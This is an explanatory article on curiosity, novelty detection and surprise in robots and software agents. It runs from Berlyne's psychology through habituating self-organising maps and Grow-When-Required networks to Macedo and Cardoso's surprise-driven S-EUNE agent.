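# Novelty seeking and surprise in robots and software agents

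## The psychology and computing behind curious machines

In robotics and artificial intelligence, novelty seeking means choosing actions because the agent expects them to lead to something new. An agent is any robot or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Since about 2000, researchers have built agents that pick out unfamiliar things, react when a forecast fails, and explore in response. *Novelty* is how much a stimulus differs from the agent's stored experience, or how rarely the agent has met it. *Surprise* is how strongly an event conflicts with what the agent expected or would have expected. An expectation here is only a forecast that the program holds or could compute on demand.

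Two designs from around 2000 deal with novelty and surprise respectively. Stephen Marsland, Ulrich Nehmzow and Jonathan Shapiro built a mobile robot that habituates, meaning that its response to a stimulus weakens as the stimulus repeats, so whatever still draws a strong response is probably new. Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso built software agents that explore unknown environments and compute how surprising each object is, given the objects they have already met. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published designs for curious learning systems in 1991.

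All of these machines address the problem of choosing what to explore without being told what matters. A robot that starts up in an office building with no map receives many sensor readings, nearly all of them useless, and has to decide where to look and where to go next. An engineer could write a rule for every case, but only by knowing the building in advance. The engineer could also let the robot learn from feedback, but *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) points out that continuous feedback is often expensive or impossible to get in navigation and robotic manipulation. The robot needs a way to rank the things around it using only its own experience.

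### Berlyne's account of curiosity

Psychologists studied this problem in animals before engineers encountered it in machines. The central figure is Daniel Berlyne of the University of Toronto. Most of his colleagues studied response selection, or what an animal will do when one stimulus appears. Berlyne, as Wu recounts in *Computational Curiosity* (2015), studied stimulus selection, or which of several conspicuous stimuli an animal will respond to when they appear at once.

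Animals explore in ways that the theories of the 1930s and 1940s did not easily explain. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article, collected the evidence. A hungry rat may spend time exploring something new before it eats, and monkeys in a closed box will work for up to nineteen hours at a stretch to open a door and see into the next room. Most theorists of the time held that behaviour serves hunger, sex, the avoidance of pain and the like, and some held that organisms try to keep stimulation to a minimum.

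Berlyne saw two biological reasons for such behaviour. First, an animal has to choose among competing responses and often lacks the information to choose well, so it benefits from seeking that information. Second, a nervous system works best under a certain load. Too much overwhelms it, and a long stay in a monotonous environment impairs it.

Berlyne distinguished between specific and diversive exploration. An animal engages in specific exploration when it seeks a particular piece of missing information, and in diversive exploration when it seeks any stimulation, typically out of boredom. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, give monkeys solving mechanical puzzles for no food as an example of specific curiosity, and rats wandering into unfamiliar parts of a maze as an example of diversive curiosity. One of Berlyne's experiments suggests that the difference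 is real. When people had seen two figures for a second or less and could ask to see one again, they tended to choose the more complex one, presumably because it had left more unresolved. After three seconds or more with each figure, they tended to choose the simpler one.

Berlyne also distinguished two kinds of curiosity by what the creature seeks. *Perceptual* curiosity is a drive toward new sensory stimuli, and it fades with exposure. *Epistemic* curiosity is a drive toward knowledge, which the creature keeps and can use later. Berlyne thought epistemic curiosity was mostly human. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, describes the boundary as blurry, because an animal that remembers a new stimulus for a long time has arguably gained knowledge too.

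Computer scientists usually treat all four terms as kinds of curiosity. But McNary (2024), who re-analyzed Berlyne's writings, argues that Berlyne used "curiosity" only for specific exploration and regarded diversive exploration as something separate, with a different cause. The distinction matters for machines because a robot that roams until its sensors register something different needs a different program from one that goes back to check a doubtful reading, even if both are called "curious".

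### What arouses curiosity

Berlyne called the relevant properties of a stimulus *collative variables* because an observer can assess them only by collating, or comparing, one thing with another. Unlike colour or loudness, novelty depends on what the observer has met before, so the same object can be new to one robot and familiar to another. Wu lists novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity as the four main collative variables.

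According to Berlyne, a stimulus is more novel the less often and less recently the observer has met it, and the less similar it is to things the observer has met. In one of his experiments, people looked at pairs of animal drawings. One drawing stayed the same from trial to trial and the other changed. Over ten trials, the participants spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing.

An object can be novel by one criterion and familiar by another. One that a robot passed once, an hour ago, is rare but fairly recent, and it may closely resemble something the robot passes every day. Anyone who turns novelty into a number has to decide how much each criterion counts. Many designs use similarity alone, but Wu describes a robot by Ogino and colleagues (2006) that combined two criteria as it learned the names of objects from a caregiver. Its program multiplied a score for infrequency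 by a score for dissimilarity, so an object had to score reasonably high on both to count as novel.

Berlyne treated *change* and *surprisingness* as supplementary to novelty. Change is a difference in a stimulus from one moment to the next. Surprisingness arises when one stimulus sets up an expectation and a later one contradicts it. People confuse surprisingness with novelty because new things are often surprising, but a familiar object in the wrong place is surprising without being new.

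*Uncertainty* arises when an observer cannot settle on a response to a stimulus because several are about equally plausible. *Conflict* arises when a stimulus prompts responses that the observer cannot carry out together, such as moving forward and moving back. It grows with the number and strength of the competing responses, how evenly matched they are, and how incompatible they are. *Complexity* is the variety within a stimulus. It depends on how many distinguishable parts the stimulus has, how different they are, and how far the observer perceives them as a single unit.

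Novelty by itself does not predict curiosity very well, at least in people. Berlyne gave subjects questions about invertebrate animals and asked which answers they most wanted to know. They picked questions about the better-known animals, along with questions they found surprising. He attributed this to conflict, since a familiar concept brings to mind more and stronger associations for an odd claim to contradict.

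### The Wundt curve

In the 1870s the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium intensity and unpleasant when strong. On a graph of pleasure against stimulation, the curve rises from indifference to a peak, then falls into displeasure. Berlyne applied this inverted U, now known as the *Wundt curve*, to the arousing power of collative variables. Too little stimulation causes boredom, too much causes anxiety, and curiosity lies in between.

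Laboratory studies had mostly found that animals approach new things, while many field studies suggested that avoidance was more common. Sheldon (1969) notes that several authors proposed an optimum level of novelty to account for both findings. Kidd and Hayden report a similar pattern in people, who are most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they have some idea of it but are not confident.

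Berlyne accepted that the peak of the curve moves with personality, culture, past experience and bodily state, but a curve with a movable peak can fit almost any result after the fact. A music experiment in *Berlyne Revisited* gives some grounds for this worry, because the shape of the curve depended on what participants were asked to rate. In the experiment, 77 women without musical training rated short excerpts. With familiarity taken into account, beauty ratings followed an inverted U as complexity rose, while pleasantness ratings fell and liking ratings went up.

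The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Berlyne's group deliberately moved the peak. They had noticed by accident that rats from a noisy room pressed a lever more for a familiar light or buzzer, while rats from a quiet room pressed more for a new one. Berlyne guessed that noise had already aroused the first group, so a new stimulus pushed them past the peak. He predicted that a stimulant drug would have the same effect, and it did. Rats on methamphetamine averaged 9.0 presses per training session for a familiar change of light and 3.9 for a new one, while rats on a placebo averaged 4.8 and 11.7. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because Berlyne made the prediction in advance and the results clearly matched it, though the experiment tested only rats' responses to lights.

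The ideal amount of novelty for an agent changes as it learns, so the programmer has to either choose an amount or write a procedure that adjusts it.

### The computing ideas

To program any of this, a designer needs ways to store experience, represent expectations, and let the result influence action. A few standard tools meet most of these needs, and the robot in the office building can illustrate them all.

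A **self-organising map** is a neural network that stores experience by sorting inputs, without labels, into a grid of learned prototypes. Suppose a robot describes every door by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for width and one for brightness. Each cell of the grid holds a prototype door, a pair of numbers that starts out random. When the robot meets a door with the values (0.4, 0.6), the program finds the closest prototype, say (0.2, 0.8), and moves it part of the way toward the input. A move of half the distance gives (0.3, 0.7). The prototypes in neighbouring cells also move toward the input, but by a smaller amount. After a few hundred doors, each common type has a prototype near it, and similar types sit close together on the grid.

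The distance from a new door to its nearest prototype in the map then serves as a measure of novelty, and it takes almost no extra computation. It captures Berlyne's criterion of similarity. Frequency affects this distance only indirectly, because common inputs pull prototypes toward themselves, so designers who want frequency to count directly add a second mechanism such as habituation.

**Subjective probability** represents an expectation as a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which an agent can calculate from its own history. If a robot has opened ten doors and found offices behind eight, it may assign 0.8 to finding an office behind the next one. A robot with a different history would assign a different number, and both would be working correctly.

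**Entropy** measures how uncertain such a set of beliefs is as a whole. Berlyne borrowed it from information theory. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the possible outcomes, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. If the robot assigns 0.8 to an office and 0.2 to a storeroom, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. At 0.5 each it reaches 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and when the robot is certain it drops to zero. With more outcomes the maximum is higher: four equally likely rooms give 2 bits.

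Human curiosity rises with entropy in at least one setting. Berlyne showed people literary quotations with two or three possible authors, each with a figure that supposedly gave the number of teachers, out of a hundred, who had chosen that author. People were more curious with three candidates than with two, and more curious when the teachers were more evenly split. Both changes raise entropy. A 90 to 10 split between two authors has an entropy of 0.47 bits, an even split between two has 1 bit, and an even split among three has 1.58 bits.

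**Prediction error** is the difference between what an agent's model predicted and what happened. If a robot's model predicts four metres of clear corridor and its range sensor measures two and a half, the error is one and a half metres. Learning programs use these errors to correct the model, and a curious agent can also use them to decide where to go. A robot can calculate entropy before it opens a door, but it can calculate prediction error only afterwards.

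**Reinforcement learning** connects measurements to behaviour. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Kidd and Hayden describe the simplest version, the bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly among several options with uncertain payoffs. The player *exploits* by taking the option that looks best so far and *explores* by trying another, which usually lowers the immediate reward but may reveal a better option.

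Robots that learn from rewards struggle when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a row of ten rooms, moves one room at a time, and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches a charger in the last room. At first it moves at random, and until it happens upon the charger it has no reward to learn from. The designer can add an **intrinsic reward**, which the agent computes for itself from its own experience, separate from success at an outside task. This might be a bonus of 1/n on the nth visit to a room. The first visit earns 1, the second 0.5 and the tenth 0.1, so returning to the rooms near the start soon earns little, and the robot has a reason to move down the row.

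People act a little as if they had such a bonus. In one bandit task that Kidd and Hayden describe, players chose between familiar and new pictures and leaned toward the new ones, even though newness had no bearing on the payoff. A visit count is only one possible source of intrinsic reward. Modirshanechi and colleagues list several others, including novelty and surprise, and the choice among them can change an agent's behaviour completely.

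### From stimulation to interest

Wu's survey work draws on Berlyne to offer a two-step scheme for comparing designs. The agent first measures how stimulating something is, using one or more collative variables, such as novelty or surprise. It then converts that measurement into *interest*, a value expressing its attraction or aversion to the stimulus.

A robot might score three doors 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for novelty, then convert each score into a level of interest. If it uses the score directly as its interest, it heads for the door at 0.9. If it uses a Wundt curve that peaks at 0.5, it heads for the door at 0.5 and may avoid the most novel one. If the first step measured surprise instead of novelty and the second stayed the same, the robot could choose an ordinary office door because its map had predicted a blank wall there.

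Real designs differ in these ways. Rob Saunders and John Gero's 2001 agents, which judged design patterns, and Macedo and Cardoso's 1999 model both measured novelty as dissimilarity to past experience. Saunders and Gero then passed the result through a Wundt curve, while Macedo and Cardoso used it directly. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 systems also used its measurement directly, but it measured prediction error. Wu describes the second step as two rules, avoiding boredom and avoiding anxiety. An agent that always prefers the higher score follows only the rule about boredom.

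The two steps are not always separate. Another of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs rewards *improvement* in prediction. Improvement is small both when the agent has already mastered something and when it cannot learn it, so the first step already favors a middle range and the second is unnecessary. Wu classes this design with those that avoid both boredom and anxiety, even though it contains no Wundt curve. Agents with quite different mechanisms can therefore behave alike, and whether a program includes the curve is a poor guide to what it will seek.

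For some jobs, a machine needs only the first step, *novelty detection*, which means flagging a stimulus as new without necessarily acting on it. A patrol robot that reports unfamiliar objects to a human guard, for example, needs a good memory of the usual objects but doesn't need a theory of which kinds of novelty are pleasant.

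## Novelty as unfamiliarity: the robot that gets used to its surroundings

*Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a novelty detector built for inspection work. People would first confirm that nothing was wrong with part of a building. The robot would learn that part, then drive through the rest and mark anything it had not encountered before.

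The robot learns what is normal because examples of normal corridors are plentiful and examples of faults are rare. Mammogram screening and machine maintenance have the same imbalance. Engineers in those fields had already trained networks on normal data and treated anything that fitted badly as suspect. Most of those networks learned from stored data before they were used, whereas the Manchester filter learned while the robot was driving.

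### From sonar readings to a novelty score

The robot was a Nomad 200, a wheeled research machine with 16 sonar sensors, which measure distance by echo. About every 10 cm the robot travels, the program takes the smoothed readings from that stretch and scales each to a number between 0 and 1. Closer objects get larger numbers, and the program cuts the readings off at about four metres. Together, the 16 numbers roughly outline the robot's surroundings.

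The list is the input to a self-organising map with a ten-by-ten grid of nodes. The winning node is the one whose prototype has the smallest sum of squared differences from the input. Its prototype and those of its eight neighbours then move a quarter of the way towards the input. Many maps of this kind lower their learning rate over time, but this one keeps it constant, so it never stops adjusting.

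The new part is a connection from each node to a single output. Marsland and colleagues call it a habituable synapse, by analogy with the junctions between nerve cells. Its strength starts at 1 and falls whenever its node wins. The novelty score for a reading is the strength of the winning node's synapse, so it is near 1 for new readings and near 0 for common ones.

The input's similarity to the prototypes determines which node wins, but this score depends only on how often that node has won before. A reading quite unlike anything in the robot's experience therefore counts as familiar if the node closest to it has won often.

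### The habituation equation

The synapse follows an equation that Stanley published in 1976 as a model of habituation in animals:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y is the strength of the synapse, y₀ its starting strength and S the stimulus, while α and τ are constants the designer picks. The stimulus lowers y, and the term α(y₀ − y) raises it again, faster the further y has fallen.

With y₀ = 1 and a constant stimulus S = 1, the strength stops falling when the two effects balance, at α(1 − y) = 1, or y = 1 − 1/α. Marsland and colleagues set α to 1.05, which gives 1 − 0.9524 = 0.0476. Even a fully familiar wall therefore produces an output of 0.0476, so they subtracted this resting value from each score before adding up the novelty in a run. The choice of α is not entirely arbitrary, because at α = 1 the resting value would be zero, and below that the strength would eventually turn negative.

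For a synapse that starts fresh, the solution is

y(t) = y₀ − (S/α)(1 − e^(−αt/τ))

The strength drops quickly at first and then levels off, on a time scale of τ/α, so a larger τ means slower habituation. The caption to the paper's first graph reverses this, presumably by mistake, because the settings in the paper agree with the equation. The winner gets τ = 3.33 so that it habituates faster than its neighbours, which get τ = 14.3. If each firing counts as one unit of time, the winner's synapse falls to 0.74 after one firing, 0.24 after five and 0.09 after ten, while a neighbour's is still at 0.50 after ten. Neighbours habituate at all because they represent similar readings, and a robot used to one stretch of wall should be partly used to a slightly different one.

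A simple counter on each node could do much of this. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *A Real–Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, reject it partly because it is biologically implausible and partly because it never forgets. The equation does allow forgetting. Setting S to 0 makes the strength climb back towards 1, so a stimulus that is absent for long enough becomes new again. The main corridor experiments left this out, so synapses outside the winning neighbourhood kept their values.

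### Three corridors

In each run the robot drove 10 metres along a corridor in Manchester's computer science building, and then someone steered it back to the start. The researchers let the filter learn on one run, then froze it on the next and only recorded its output. Each run gave about a hundred scores, so the total above the resting value could in principle reach about 95.

In the first corridor, which had painted breezeblock walls and wooden doors, the total fell from 9.17 to 0.30 over six runs. Part of that drop arises because the first run was a learning run and the last was frozen, and a filter that learns during a run lowers its own later scores. But the trend is just as clear within each kind of run, with totals of 9.17, 1.34 and 0.52 for the three learning runs and 2.64, 1.07 and 0.30 for the three frozen runs. The filter got used to plain wall almost at once but took longer with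 doorways, because the robot passed few of them and sensed each from many angles.

The researchers then opened a door and put a cardboard box in the doorway to stop the robot from driving through. The infra-red sensors that steered the robot detected the box, but the sonar did not. The frozen filter's total rose to 1.44, with a burst of output at the door and no novelty elsewhere in the corridor. After two more learning runs, the total was 0.01.

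Next they moved the trained robot to other corridors and compared it with a control filter, which had learned in a large open area.

| Test corridor | Filter trained in the first corridor | Filter trained in the open area |
|---|---|---|
| Similar corridor | 3.38 | 27.09 |
| Wider corridor, brick on one side and glass on the other | 9.68 | 27.75 |

In the similar corridor, the output was especially high at only one doorway. The researchers inspected it and found that it was set deeper into the wall than the doorways in the first corridor.

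These totals fall in the order expected of a measure of unfamiliarity. However, each comes from a single run in a corridor where nothing moved, and Marsland and colleagues give no rate of false alarms. Even so, the results varied somewhat between runs. A thin crack in the first corridor's wall registered on the first and third runs but not on the second, because the sonar picked it up only from certain positions.

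The peak scores point to a weakness in the design. With the filter from the first corridor, the highest score was 0.65 at the open door, in the similar corridor and in the glass-walled one. A synapse unchanged by training would have given 1, as some did for the filter trained in the open. So even the strangest features of the glass-walled corridor, including a very deep doorway and a row of shiny display boards, must have matched nodes that training had already weakened. Because the three scores are identical, it may have been the same node each time.

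The robot followed the wall using a routine it had learned beforehand. The filter's novelty score did not affect its route or speed, so the robot was not seeking novelty.

### Robots that act on the score

The same team had already tried letting novelty steer a robot. *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a small Fischertechnik robot with four light sensors, one facing in each direction. The team coined "neotaxis" from the Greek for turning towards new things.

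Each sensor had its own filter. The input was the current brightness and the five previous readings, which let the filter tell a steady light from a flashing one. The robot had so little memory that each map held only twelve nodes, arranged in a ring. At every cycle the program compared the four novelty scores and turned the robot towards the highest if it exceeded a threshold. A node that had never fired took priority over the rest.

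In the main test the robot turned towards a steady light, then a slowly flashing one, then a faster one. When the researchers then switched off the steady light, the robot turned back to where that light had been if forgetting was turned on, but did not react if it was off. Presumably the robot had grown used to darkness on that sensor before the test began and, with forgetting on, the filter lost that familiarity while the light was on.

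Neotaxis falls well short of exploration because the robot responds to a light that its sensors have already detected and has no estimate of what it might find by driving elsewhere. Some art-making agents later used this kind of habituating map more ambitiously.

The word-learning robot mentioned earlier, a humanoid in Osaka, used novelty to choose what to learn about. In *How can humanoid acquire lexicon?*, Ogino, Kikuchi and Asada (2006) started from the puzzle of how infants can learn the right meaning of a new word from a single lesson, even though the caregiver who says it could be referring to many things.

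The robot measures novelty by multiplying two scores, infrequency and dissimilarity. Infrequency comes from habituation, as in the Manchester filter. Dissimilarity, as Wu describes it, is higher for visual features that the robot has not yet tied to another word, so it depends less on appearance than its name suggests. Suppose a caregiver says an unknown word in front of three objects. A cup that the robot sees often and can already name might score 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A ball that it sees often but cannot name gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a rarely seen toy that it cannot name gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The robot attends to the toy, which is a sensible guess about what the new word means.

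The robot learned words faster with this form of curiosity than without it. A later version, described in *Lexical Acquisition using the Active Nature Based on Saliency* (Kikuchi, Ogino and Asada, 2008), used curiosity to set the robot's learning rate as well as its attention, and used self-organising maps to represent an object's shape regardless of viewpoint.

Researchers still study curiosity about words, though their methods have changed. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) uses active inference, in which a robot uses a predictive model to help choose its actions. It also tests exceptions to rules by including a few commands that call for reversed or inconsistent actions. Performance is expected to dip and then recover, as it does when children who have memorised irregular forms start to apply the general rule to everything.

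### A network that grows

Marsland and colleagues knew that their fixed-size map could fill up, because a designer has to choose the number of nodes before the robot has seen anything. If the environment is richer than expected, new readings either shift old prototypes away from what they represented, so the robot forgets something it had learned, or match nodes that have already habituated, so the robot treats the new readings as normal. The peaks of 0.65 in the corridors look like an early case of the second problem.

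In 2002 the same three researchers published a remedy, the Grow-When-Required network. It starts with two nodes and adds more when its inputs require them. For each input, the program finds the two best-matching nodes and links them as neighbours. It then checks the best match in two ways.

One check measures how well the input fits the winning prototype. The program computes an activation, e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two, so a perfect fit gives 1 and a worse fit gives less. The other check measures the winner's experience by the strength of its synapse. If both numbers are below their thresholds, the program adds a node halfway between the winner and the input, with a synapse of strength 1. It also deletes links that have gone unused for too long and nodes with no links left.

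The program needs to check how often a node has fired as well as how well it fits, because a node can fit badly for two reasons. It may still be moving into place if it has fired only once or twice, and the program should let it keep adjusting. A node that fits badly after firing often already represents something else. Vieira Neto's *On-line Visual Novelty Detection in Autonomous Mobile Robots* lists typical thresholds of 0.9 for activation and 0.3 for the synapse. With these, the network adds a node when the input is more than about 0.105 from the nearest prototype and that prototype has already been the closest match four or five times.

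Distance therefore affects the novelty judgment directly, which it did not do in the fixed map. A reading unlike any before it no longer has to be classed as familiar just because its nearest node has habituated. Growing networks are also attractive for continual learning, in which a system has to learn new material without overwriting the old, because a new node can hold the new material while distant nodes stay as they were.

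It is harder to show that the network beats other detectors. Pitonakova and Bullock (2020), in *The robustness-fidelity trade-off in Grow When Required neural networks*, cite earlier comparisons on visual tasks in which it did about as well as a Hopfield network and incremental principal component analysis. A Hopfield network stores whole patterns and recalls the closest, while incremental principal component analysis compresses images into a few main directions of variation. The network's advantages are mostly practical. It needs no labelled examples and, unlike some statistical detectors, does not require the data to follow a bell curve. It also compresses what it has seen, whereas a detector built on support vector machines needs more computation as the number of samples it has learned grows.

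The network needs more tuning than its name suggests. Pitonakova and Bullock ran it on a simulated robot in a room and a corridor, a hundred times per condition, with the details of the walls shuffled each time. One version, called Specialist, gives each node only a few inputs and requires a close fit. It needed a median of about 300 nodes and 13 passes to learn a ten-metre corridor. Rapid Growth, a version of their own that generalises more, needed 46 nodes and 3 passes. Both could reliably spot a single new object. But the best settings for the standard network differed between the room and the corridor, which is a drawback for a method meant to work without advance knowledge of the building. Rapid Growth and a more cautious version, Balanced Growth, avoid some of this tuning by letting each node take as many inputs as the scene provides.

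### From sonar to colour vision

Sonar gives a very coarse picture. In one of the Manchester corridors, notice boards hung above the height of the sensors, so the filter could never have reported a new one. Marsland and colleagues tried a black-and-white camera in 2001, but had to point it at the wall from close up. Vieira Neto and Nehmzow, in *Real-time Automated Visual Inspection using Mobile Robots* (2007), gave the growing network a colour camera with a wide view.

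A camera image has far too many pixels to use directly as input, so the program first computes a saliency map, which scores each part of the image by how much it differs from its surroundings in brightness, colour and edge direction. It then cuts out a patch of 24 by 24 pixels around each of the nine highest-scoring points and summarises each patch in four numbers. Three describe how the red, green and blue values vary together, which changes little with the lighting. These three do not distinguish shades of grey, so the fourth records the spread of brightness. The network receives the four numbers for one patch at a time and gives each patch a novelty score.

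Novelty differs from saliency, which is a measure of how much a patch stands out from the rest of the same image. The network compares the patch with everything the robot has seen before. A bright poster on a wall is as salient on the robot's hundredth visit as on its first, but by then it is no longer novel.

The test arena was a square of cardboard boxes. The robot drove five laps with learning on, until the novelty scores had fallen, and then the researchers turned learning off and put an orange ball in one corner. On every lap, the scores rose when the ball came into view. The researchers then let the network get used to the ball and tried a grey box, which was much less conspicuous against the grey floor. The network detected the box but not floor reflections of very similar colours in the same image. The researchers also marked the new objects by hand and found a statistically significant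 match with the network's output. The system could process eight images a second on an 850 MHz processor, though the experiments used one a second.

Vieira Neto also tried describing each image as a whole, without patches. The whole-image version learned the arena in two laps with six nodes, while the version with patches needed four laps and 21 nodes. Both detected the ball, but the patches also showed where in the image it was, and they preserve small details that an average over the whole image would dilute. Both versions respond only to colour and brightness, so they would probably miss a new object with the same colours as the cardboard, whatever its shape.

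### Forgetting

If a detector never forgets, anything that recurs often enough becomes normal to it, even something that appears once a month. That may be wrong for an inspection robot. Marsland and colleagues turned on the recovery term, which lets the filter forget, and tested it with the corridor door. The robot had already learned the corridor with the door closed. It then learned the corridor with the door open, and after each learning run the researchers closed the door and recorded the frozen filter's output. As the open door became familiar over three rounds, the closed door became steadily more novel.

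They had set τ to 100 for synapses at rest, and estimated that a fully habituated synapse would recover in about 280 presentations. By then, the equation gives a strength of 0.95. At one reading every 10 cm, 280 presentations take 28 metres of driving, or just under three runs, which fits what happened to the closed door.

That is also a short distance, so a robot with this setting could inspect one long corridor and treat its starting point as new when it returns. Forgetting depends on the number of readings, not on elapsed time, so a robot switched off overnight forgets nothing. Stanley's equation also has no long-term memory, so a forgotten door takes as long to learn the second time as the first. Marsland and colleagues mention a rival model by Wang and Hsu in which relearning is quicker, but they chose Stanley's because it is simpler.

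With forgetting on, the filter accounts for all three of Berlyne's criteria for novelty: frequency, recency and similarity. But the corridor experiments don't establish the right value of τ for recovery, which depends on which rare events someone wants the robot to report.

### Noise

Strictly speaking, every noisy reading is new, because the robot has never received exactly those numbers before. The map handles this by grouping similar readings. If the noise is small compared with the range of readings a node covers, the same node wins each time and its synapse weakens as usual. Irregular timing also caused false detections in the neotaxis robot, whose program could not always read its sensors at even intervals. When the intervals were uneven, a flashing light produced an unexpected pattern, which the filter occasionally scored as new.

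A finer-grained network is more sensitive to noise, because it detects smaller differences and noise consists mostly of these. When Pitonakova and Bullock added random errors to the inputs, which were scaled from 0 to 1, Specialist could learn the corridor in time only if the errors' standard deviation was below 0.01. With more noise, it grew to about ten times the size of the other networks and signalled novelty whether or not anything was new. Rapid Growth, which lumps the most together, handled the noise best.

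All the versions still detected the new object in roughly 70% of corridor runs or more, noise included. For Specialist, that figure is weak evidence of an ability to detect novelty, because a detector that always reports novelty would also detect every new object.

### Familiar things in new places

The filter gave no response to a crack in the wall about seven metres along the glass-walled corridor in Manchester, because the first corridor had a similar crack. The neotaxis robot, by contrast, turned towards a familiar light if it appeared on a different sensor, because each of the robot's four filters had a separate memory. Its designers saw this as a fault, so they made the robot rotate through a full circle whenever something registered as new, pausing every 90 degrees so that all four filters could learn it.

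Both behaviours follow from a correct calculation. Novelty always depends on what the input includes, and the corridor filter's input did not include location. Whether that is acceptable depends on the robot's job. A cleaning robot can safely ignore a second chair identical to the first, but a security robot should probably not ignore a second intruder because it has already detected one.

Pitonakova and Bullock tested this by adding four boxes to their simulated room, one at a time. The networks usually reported the first box in around 90% of runs. When a new box appeared every five laps, Specialist reported the fourth in only about 30%, and a version called Generalist in about 45%. The later boxes looked much like the first, and by then the robot had got used to boxes.

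Removals were even harder for most of the networks to detect. The robot first learned the room with all four boxes in place, or the corridor with its doors open, and the researchers then removed the boxes or closed the doors one by one. Rapid Growth detected only about 15 to 25% of the changes. Generalist and Balanced Growth usually detected 40 to 60%, and neither ever beat Specialist. Removing a box exposes bare wall, which the robot has often seen before, so nothing in view is unfamiliar except the absence of a box in that spot.

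Adding the robot's coordinates to the input helped with both problems. Bare wall in a particular corner can then register as new, even though the robot has often seen bare wall elsewhere. With coordinates, all the networks detected every added box in the room and were significantly better at detecting removals. However, a real robot has to estimate its position, and Pitonakova and Bullock did not test what happens when that estimate is inaccurate.

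## Surprise as a failed expectation: the agents of Macedo and Cardoso

The growing networks often missed the removal of a box, but a program that had predicted a box there would detect the change at once. Macedo and Cardoso, working in Coimbra, Portugal, built agents that make such predictions and react when a prediction is wrong.

*Modeling Forms of Surprise in an Artificial Agent* (Macedo and Cardoso, 2001) introduced S-EUNE, a program that explores a simulated world of buildings. EUNE stands for "Emotional-based Exploration of UNcertain and UNknown Environments", and the S marks a version whose only emotion is surprise. S-EUNE predicts whatever it cannot yet sense about each building, computes how surprising the building is, and goes to the one with the highest score. The Manchester robot's novelty score, by contrast, does not determine where the robot goes.

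### The Bielefeld model

Macedo and Cardoso took the overall plan of their agent from a theory of human surprise that Meyer, Reisenzein and Schützwohl developed at the University of Bielefeld and published in 1997. Macedo (2009), in *Artificial Surprise*, a chapter with Reisenzein among its co-authors, sets the theory out. People carry schemas, which are organised sets of beliefs about what objects, places and events are normally like. An unconscious mechanism keeps comparing the schemas in use with whatever comes in. While the two agree, a person can act more or less automatically. When they disagree, four things happen:

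1. The mechanism registers that the event does not fit and measures by how much.
2. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, it interrupts what the person was doing, turns attention to the event and produces the feeling of surprise.
3. The person examines the event. Did I see that correctly? What caused it? Is it good or bad for me, and does it affect what I am doing?
4. The person reacts if necessary, and revises the schema that failed.

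In this account, surprise makes a person aware that a belief has failed and provides the initial motivation to investigate why. Both effects help the person deal with the event now and predict the next one.

Psychologists disagree about whether surprise is an emotion, partly because the feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. Macedo and Cardoso added a wish to be surprised, which the Bielefeld model does not include, and their agent tries to maximise surprise. This turns a mechanism for coping with failed forecasts into a reason to go somewhere, and it is the most questionable step in the design.

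### A post office, a round window and a house with no facade

The Bielefeld theory does not specify what a program should count as an expectation. People are often surprised by things they had never thought about, so a list of explicit predictions is not enough. Andrew Ortony and Derek Partridge worked on this problem in 1987, and Macedo and Cardoso adopted their answer, in which surprise has three sources.

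One source of surprise is the failure of an *active* expectation, a prediction the agent has already made. S-EUNE can detect a building's shape from a distance but learns its function only on arrival, so it predicts the function. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.66 to the building being a hotel and 0.30 to it being a church. If the building turns out to be a post office, the prediction has failed.

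Surprise can also come from the failure of a *passive* expectation, one the agent had not worked out but could have. Suppose S-EUNE comes across a building with a round window. It had made no prediction about windows, but it can now find from its memory that it would have given a rectangular window a probability of 0.67 and a square one 0.22. The round window therefore conflicts with what it implicitly believed.

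The remaining source of surprise is an incongruity that the agent recognises only after the fact. For example, S-EUNE meets a house with no facade. Every building in its memory has one, so it could not have derived the possibility of a building without one. It retrieves the norm that buildings have facades only when it meets the house that violates it.

Ortony and Partridge also separated *immutable* beliefs, which the agent takes to be always true, from *typical* ones, which hold most of the time. S-EUNE treats this distinction as a matter of degree and calculates the degree from its records. In one example, its memory contains 90 houses, 50 of one design and 40 of another. All have square facades, so the belief that houses have square facades is immutable. The belief that houses have square windows has a probability of only 0.55, presumably because only the 50 houses of the first design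 have them.

S-EUNE departs from Ortony and Partridge's proposal in two ways. They proposed that a typical belief causes less surprise when it fails as a passive expectation than as an active one, but S-EUNE gives both the same score. They also allowed after-the-fact incongruities to vary in strength, but S-EUNE always gives them the maximum of 1. Both departures make sense because the program's score depends only on probabilities, not on when the agent worked them out. A missing facade has a probability of zero in memory, so in practice it is an extreme case of the round window.

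### How S-EUNE explores

The user lays out the world in advance. Each object has a structure (the shapes of its roof, door, windows and facade), a function (such as house, church or hotel) and a behaviour (such as standing still). S-EUNE stores each type of object it has met as a separate case, with a count of the encounters.

The agent then repeats a cycle until no unknown objects are left. It senses the buildings within range and fills in missing information by applying Bayes's rule to its remembered cases. If 12 of the 20 steep-roofed buildings in its memory were hotels and 8 were churches, it gives the next steep-roofed building a 0.6 probability of being a hotel. It computes a surprise score for each building from the visible parts and the predictions, and goes to the building with the highest score. There it learns the building's function, updates the score, stores the case and adjusts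 its counts. It also produces a matching facial expression, with raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth.

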